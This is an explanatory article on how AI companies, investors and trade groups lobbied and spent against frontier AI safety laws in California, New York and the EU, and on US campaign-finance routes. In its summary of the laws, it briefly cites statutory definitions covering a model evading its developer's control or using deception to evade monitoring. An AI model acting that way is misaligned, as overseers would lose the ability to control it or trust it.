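# Industry-funded campaigns and political spending against AI safety regulation

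## The rules at issue and the legal routes for political money

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their investors and their trade associations have paid for lobbying, advertising, research and election campaigns to stop, weaken or replace laws on the safety of advanced AI. They say they want a single national standard that leaves companies room to innovate. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, holds that only the federal government should regulate AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes the political network Leading the Future as an opponent of rules that "constrain" innovation. The network is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

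Safety-aligned donors fund the opposite campaign, for stricter laws. These people, foundations and companies want legal duties to replace the voluntary promises that many developers now make. The best known is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees. It supports state laws like those of California and New York and has given money to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety regulation. Anthropic is also OpenAI's commercial rival and is itself subject to these laws.

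### What the laws require of a developer

Both sides are fighting over frontier AI rules, meaning laws that put safety duties on developers of the AI models that use the most computing power. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York settled the final wording of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note to clients of the law firm Skadden. The three laws share most of their structure, so California's text (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) is a fair guide to how they work.

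The law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in that case, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces; stealing them amounts to stealing the model). The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before it releases a new model. A company that doesn't follow its own plan can be fined. The law sets no test that a model must pass, so a company that writes a less demanding plan has less to comply with.

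The plan must deal with "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Harm from information that was already public in similar form does not count.

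Developers must report safety incidents, including loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring outside a test, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay out of public records, but from 2027 the public receives a yearly anonymised summary. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

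California also bars developers from punishing employees who assess these risks for reporting a serious danger, and from using contracts to silence them. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

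The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. California's attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum the laws count as "large", $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. New York's act expressly bars private lawsuits over violations.

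### How a compute threshold decides who is covered

In California and New York, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A data centre that sustained 10^19 operations per second would reach the threshold in about 116 days. The count includes the original training run and later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour). The rules also cover a developer that has begun a run and intends to use that much computing power, so the duties apply before the model is finished.

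Developers above the compute line that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have the full set of duties. Those with less revenue must still publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines described above apply only to large developers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model is not covered unless it uses 10^26 operations of its own. These limits bear on the common claim that such laws burden small companies.

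Legislators favour compute because a company can estimate it before training starts and outsiders have some chance of checking it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both qualities, among other factors, when it reviews the law's definitions each year from 2027. But the compute used to train a model may not reflect how dangerous it is. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and would then need further legislation.

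### One national rule or many state rules

A company that sells the same model in every state has reason to want a single set of rules. It could have to report the same incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, to different agencies. New York alone also requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The count covers AI bills of every kind, and only a handful concern frontier AI. CCIA also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt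 AI.

Law firms that advise developers disagree about how serious the duplication is. Levi and colleagues wrote of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine described the three frontier laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, already a national standard. The content of a single federal law matters more than the number of laws. A company that objected only to duplication could accept a strict federal law, but one that objected to the duties themselves would gain most from a weak federal law, or from a ban on state laws without replacing them.

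Congress has considered three legal devices for limiting state AI laws. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports and preempted the states, New York's 72-hour deadline would no longer apply. Floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so New York's deadline would survive but another state's 30-day deadline would not. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, and it does not require a federal standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026 with the same 10^26 threshold, at first barred new state duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors announced a change to floor preemption.

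States moved first because Congress had passed no frontier law and because one large state's law can have national effect. Developers release their models nationwide, so they cannot easily avoid California or New York. California's legislators allowed for a future federal law in SB 53. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and developers may meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. It also bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

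### The routes open to a donor

A company may spend as much as it likes on lobbying Congress and federal officials if it registers with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. An organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt from registering only if its lobbying costs do not exceed $16,000 a quarter, and an outside firm only if its lobbying income does not exceed $3,500. Registrants report their lobbying every quarter and their political contributions twice a year. These filings show how much a company spent and on which subjects, but not what its lobbyists said. Each state sets its own rules for lobbying its government.

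Trade associations lobby on behalf of many companies and file under their own names. When CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, which he later signed, the letter carried only the association's name. Federal registrants must identify affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying, according to the Government Accountability Office's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*. But the filings give one total for the association and do not divide it among the members.

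Gifts to candidates are the most tightly limited route, and the sums allowed are trivial for a donor with millions to spend. Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026, according to *Contribution limits to nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. A company may sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which raises money from the company's shareholders, executives and their families and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Campaigns name donors of more than $200 in regular public reports to the FEC.

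The Supreme Court made the large sums possible on 21 January 2010, when it decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. It struck down the ban on companies and unions paying for independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that call for a named candidate's election or defeat and that no candidate or party has helped to plan. The Court reasoned that spending a candidate does not control cannot corrupt that candidate. The FEC (2010) noted at the time that the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and the duty to disclose remained in place. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court extended the Supreme Court's reasoning and held that the government cannot cap gifts to groups that make only independent expenditures. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the super PAC to that ruling.

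A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. If it plans an advertisement with a campaign, the cost counts as a contribution to that campaign and the ordinary limits apply. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may all donate to super PACs, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. An AI company that holds a federal contract therefore may not donate to super PACs, though its executives may still give as individuals.

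Super PACs disclose spending faster than they disclose donors. Until the 20th day before an election, a committee must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they add up to $10,000 in a race. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. The committee names its donors only in its monthly or quarterly reports, so voters may see an advertisement weeks before they can find out who funded the committee that paid for it.

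A 501(c)(4) organisation is a "social welfare" non-profit, named after the section of the tax code that covers it. It may lobby freely and do some election work, and it need not name its donors publicly. If it buys its own advertisements for or against a candidate, it must report those purchases to the FEC once they pass $250 for an election, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. The statute also requires some information on contributors. The organisation can also donate to a super PAC, which then lists the organisation as the donor in its report. The original source of the money may therefore not become public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* acknowledges.

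Issue advertising promotes or attacks a policy without telling anyone how to vote. A company or non-profit may spend any amount on it, and an advertisement urging viewers to call their senator about an AI bill triggers no FEC report unless it is an "electioneering communication". This is a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that refers to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. A sponsor that spends more than $10,000 a year on these must report to the FEC by the following day. The definition does not cover online video.

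Grants to think tanks are the hardest political money to trace. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which forbids them to support or oppose candidates but does not require them to publish their donors' names. Research grants do not appear in FEC filings or the lobbying register. A private foundation must list its grants in its annual tax return, but a company does not have to, and readers of a policy paper depend on the author or the institute to say who paid for it.

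### One gift of $10 million, two routes

If an investor gives $10 million to a super PAC on 1 July of an election year, the committee's next periodic report lists the investor, the date and the amount. That report appears in August if the committee files monthly and by October if it files quarterly. The committee also reports each large advertising purchase within two days and names the candidate the advertising helps or hurts. If the super PAC passes the money to a sister committee, both report the transfer, so a patient reader can trace it. Koltai did this with Leading the Future, whose filings show $20 million going to a committee that courts Democratic voters and another $20 million to one that courts Republicans.

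Now suppose the investor gives the same $10 million to a 501(c)(4) organisation, which spends $4 million on issue advertising and donates $6 million to a super PAC. The public sees nothing on 1 July. Viewers of the issue advertisements see the organisation's name. The super PAC's report lists $6 million from the organisation, and its 24- and 48-hour reports show how it spent the money. The organisation's public annual tax return gives its total income but not the investor's name. The FEC warns that federal law forbids giving in another person's name, so the investor may not use the organisation as a conduit. However, the investor may lawfully make a general gift that the organisation's managers decide how to spend.

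Either side can use either route, and an investor who gives to a 501(c)(4) organisation can still choose to disclose the donation. Anthropic announced its donations to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation. The group has received millions more from donors whose names are not public, according to the Los Angeles Times.

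## Lobbying over Europe's rules for general-purpose models, 2023–2026

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that regulated AI according to its use. It would ban some uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, and leave most others almost untouched. This scheme fits badly with what the act later called general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the model's developer should have its own duties or whether the law should bind only the company that puts the model to a risky use. Large developers lobbied against having duties of their own.

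### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta on the draft act

According to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on Commission records released under freedom-of-information rules, three OpenAI staff met officials in Brussels in June 2022, months before the company released ChatGPT. They worried that the act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper opposing an amendment that would have made a generative system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI argued that a separate duty to label AI-generated content was enough.

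The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. In May he also said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

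The order of events is consistent with successful lobbying by OpenAI, but others also wanted this result. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, and when Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed a similar rule in March 2023, the conservative member Axel Voss objected that it would make many harmless activities high-risk.

Parliament instead created a separate category for "foundation models", the usual name in 2023 for what the final act calls general-purpose models. Article 28b of its text required developers to show the authorities what foreseeable risks these models posed to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

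Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments held the final negotiations behind closed doors. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained the companies' position papers from the Swedish government. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) gives the fullest account of what the companies asked for at this stage. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when they are deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that developers keep off the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording for dozens of articles beside the three institutions' versions. All three companies opposed the copyright summary, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome".

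The group counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them (87%) and civil society had 12. The group later put the corporate share for that year at 78%. Meeting counts measure access, and the EU Transparency Register records the budgets lobbyists declare, but only the position papers show what a company wanted changed.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

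The American companies had European allies. In a 2023 open letter, 150 European companies claimed that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They predicted that companies developing or using foundation models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and that the productivity gap with the United States would widen. One of the letter's three initiators was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs.

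O was also an adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring by former Google and Meta researchers, and became its main lobbyist. He wrote that the foundation-model rules amounted to a ban on European large language models. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), France's public-ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million.

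Mistral had 22 employees but unusual access to policymakers. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. They also dined with President Macron at the Élysée Palace. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that the country's top leaders had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, some of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its lobbying papers, which the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government took up this argument.

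In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing statutory duties for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023), initially without sanctions (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets covering each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines (Agence Europe, *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*). Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' position.

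The cost argument is strongest for a company like Mistral, because a uniform duty to test and document models burdens a small developer more than one with Google's revenue. The companies also had a point about liability, since a developer cannot foresee every use of a model that thousands of businesses adapt.

But a business that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain it. A law that binds only that business gives the duty to the party least able to fulfil it. That business would often be European. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected European companies to mostly build applications on American models.

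### What the December 2023 deal kept

After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, negotiators rejected the three governments' main request. The act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

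Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold that California and New York later chose. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the EU threshold. Fines for general-purpose model developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

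The final act met some of the companies' demands but not others. For models below the threshold, it dropped the general duty in Article 28b to assess risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Microsoft had asked negotiators to drop the requirement for independent experts, and the act requires developers to test the most powerful models but not to use outside testers. The act kept the summary of training content despite objections from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the summary must cover all training content, not just copyrighted material as in Parliament's version.

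Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also satisfied. The two companies probably influenced the deal, since they had access to ministers and the governments adopted their arguments. It is harder to say how much, because France and Germany also wanted AI industries of their own. Two months later Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory reported their suspicion but cited no document that proves it.

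### The Code of Practice

The act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Because signing was optional and the code would have been of little use if no large developer signed it, these companies had leverage that they lacked during the legislative process. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign.

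Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the general meetings, they submitted questions through an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. These organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. The investigation relies partly on anonymous participants, but it also quotes confidential company papers, so the companies' requests can be compared with the next draft.

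The second draft, of December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words to have it moved to an optional list, and the third draft moved it there. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups protested that the draft departed from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which counts risks to fundamental rights among those that general-purpose AI can cause. The final Code did not return discrimination to the mandatory list, but the risks closest to those in the American frontier laws stayed on it. The list names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

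Copyright followed a similar course at first. The second draft required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers obtain from others. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked that due diligence be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft asked developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, and the final Code dropped the measure. The third draft had also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses with reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output, but here the final Code is stricter. It requires signatories to prohibit such uses in their terms and to build safeguards against infringing output.

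The industry paper also opposed mandatory outside risk assessments, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The industry had less success on this point, as the final Code requires independent external evaluation of the most powerful models, though developers may skip it if their model is as safe as one already assessed or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

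The match between the companies' wording and the next draft is the best evidence in the European record that lobbying changed a text, but it does not show that company pressure was the only cause. The Commission that took office in December 2024 was already cutting rules in the name of competitiveness, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The US government also pressed for changes, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission against the Code, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

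The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The trade group CCIA, which represents several of the largest developers, said the same day that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (CCIA Europe, *AI Act*, 2025). Yet most large developers signed, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

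Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* gives some support to the complaint about legal uncertainty, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. The Commission nevertheless promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from any of the act's duties.

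### The stop-the-clock letter and the Digital Omnibus

A week before the Code appeared, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models due within weeks. They argued mainly for legal certainty, saying companies could not prepare for rules while the guidance on how to comply was unfinished. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the general-purpose duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

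In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have started to apply. Its text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes the start dates for high-risk systems but not the start date for the general-purpose duties.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
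|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of the general-purpose duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for uses such as recruitment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

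The chief executives had asked for a 24-month delay on everything. They got 16 months for one group of high-risk systems, 12 for the other, and nothing for general-purpose models. Their argument about legal certainty had a factual basis, because the bodies responsible for the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. The EU cited both problems as its reason for the postponement. The letter may have made the postponement easier to propose, but the missing standards would have been a reason for it even without the letter.

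The Omnibus widens the remit of the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible for general-purpose models. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the office now also supervises certain AI systems that developers build on their own models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. But the law removes the Commission's power under the 2024 act to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. The stated reason is that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. A developer that stays outside the Code, as Meta did, must still satisfy the AI Office that it meets the act's duties, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it if it does not.

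## The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California on 7 February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models. He represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which SB 53, California's current law, does not do. The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

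### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Newsom, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on the same duties for the new version. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year from 2027, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

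Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. As under SB 53, harm from information that was already public did not count.

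Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could be fully shut down and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests for critical harm, the conditions for a shutdown and the risks of others modifying the model later. Developers could design their own tests, but the protocol had to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it. They had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

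The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, submit an annual statement to the attorney general signed by a senior executive, and, from 2026, have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and made cloud providers identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

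SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue in civil court for damages and court orders. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A court deciding whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" would have considered, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

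### What the August amendments removed

Amendments in August weakened the bill. The most significant one limited when the attorney general could sue, according to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings. The earlier version would have let the state act against negligent safety practices before anyone was harmed. Anthropic asked for the change, and Brookings judged that it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered.

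| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's powers | Could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | Ordinary civil liability |
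| Regulator | A Frontier Model Division that reviewed developers' certifications and accredited auditors | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models that approved thresholds and other regulations |
| Shutdown capability | "A covered model", without qualification | Only models the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold and a cost above $10 million |

The final text leaves the attorney general slightly more power than Brookings described. It ties civil penalties to harm or an imminent threat, but it lists court orders as a remedy without that condition. Brookings expected "reasonable care" to produce less rigorous safety work than "reasonable assurance" but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. It expected removing the perjury penalty to have little effect, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury.

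### From the Senate vote to the governor's desk

Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and asked for comments. He wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, was among the first organisations he approached. Organised opposition grew after the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento, the state capital, that spring. Newsom took no position, but at an AI symposium in May he warned lawmakers against chasing "a shiny object", according to Local News Matters (2024). He also said that California had "an obligation to lead".

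The bill's opponents went public in June. On June 19, Andreessen Horowitz published an interview in which its partner Anjney Midha said founders and investors felt "blindsided". The same week, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, started an online petition (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Y Combinator sent two Assembly committee chairs a letter warning that the bill could "undermine competition", and more than 130 start-up founders eventually signed it. Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta had a direct stake, since users had downloaded its open Llama models more than 300 million times.

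Andreessen Horowitz also set up a website against the bill, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Form letters make it easy for voters to object to a bill, so the number of letters is weak evidence of how many voters had read it.

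Wiener answered Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator on 1 July in a letter that accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions". He later told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". The two firms said they were defending small companies against the AI giants, which they argued wanted the bill to protect them from competitors. But Transformer found that no large technology company publicly supported it. An Assembly committee's analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and Meta as having concerns.

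The trade associations TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress also lobbied against the bill. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against it directly or belonged to an association that did. Transformer cautioned that a member doesn't necessarily share every position its association takes. Anthropic, for example, offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

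Most of the prominent opponents spoke out in August. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter on August 2, one of a wave of letters, white papers and op-eds that Pirate Wires described that week. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued in a Fortune op-ed that the shutdown rule would devastate the open-source community. *Lies and deception*, an article by Lovely that is openly hostile to Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the firm had invested in Li's own $1 billion AI company and that she did not disclose this in the op-ed.

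In mid-August eight Democratic members of the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against the bill. They claimed that it would make companies follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. The final bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then called the bill "ill informed" in a statement that cited Li and the eight members. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state.

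OpenAI sent its own letter to Wiener and Newsom on 20 August, arguing that the bill would stifle innovation and drive talent out of California, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s opposition to California’s AI bill ‘makes no sense,’ says state senator* (2024). Lovely noted that OpenAI made few arguments about the bill's text and cited the opposition of Pelosi and the House members. Several of the statements that reached Newsom in August therefore relied on one another, so the opposition was less independent than it looked.

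Encode Justice lobbied for the bill, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks advised on it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it, and more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic signed a statement of support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, backed its protections for whistleblowers. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about those protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

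The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate's margin had fallen from 31 votes to 21, even though the August amendments had weakened the bill. Opponents then concentrated on Newsom, urging him in an *Open Letter* to veto the bill, which they said would stifle open-source development and chill investment. Andreessen Horowitz had by then hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, Lovely reported.

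### What the lobbying filings show

California's filings do not show how much the campaign cost. Employers of lobbyists report a total for each quarter and need not divide it among bills, according to CalMatters's (2024) analysis of the third quarter of 2024, which covers the last months of the fight. All interests together spent nearly $168 million on lobbying that quarter, a record.

Google spent the most, at more than $10.7 million. It had never before spent more than $1.3 million in a quarter, and its average in the first half of 2024 was about $261,000, according to LAist (2024). Most of the money went toward fighting bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. Google gave $7 million to the trade group CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, which together spent $9.7 million on media consulting and advertising against those bills. That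 leaves about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047, so treating the full $10.7 million as spending against SB 1047 overstates Google's share about tenfold or more.

The filings also say little about the firm that campaigned hardest. Andreessen Horowitz's influence came largely through open letters, a podcast and a website, and through its contacts with founders and politicians. Its financial interest is easier to establish. It told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and both it and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI. Martin Casado, one of its partners and among the bill's loudest critics, conceded after the veto: "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?" (Fortune (2024) published the remark that December.)

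### Jail, open models and start-ups

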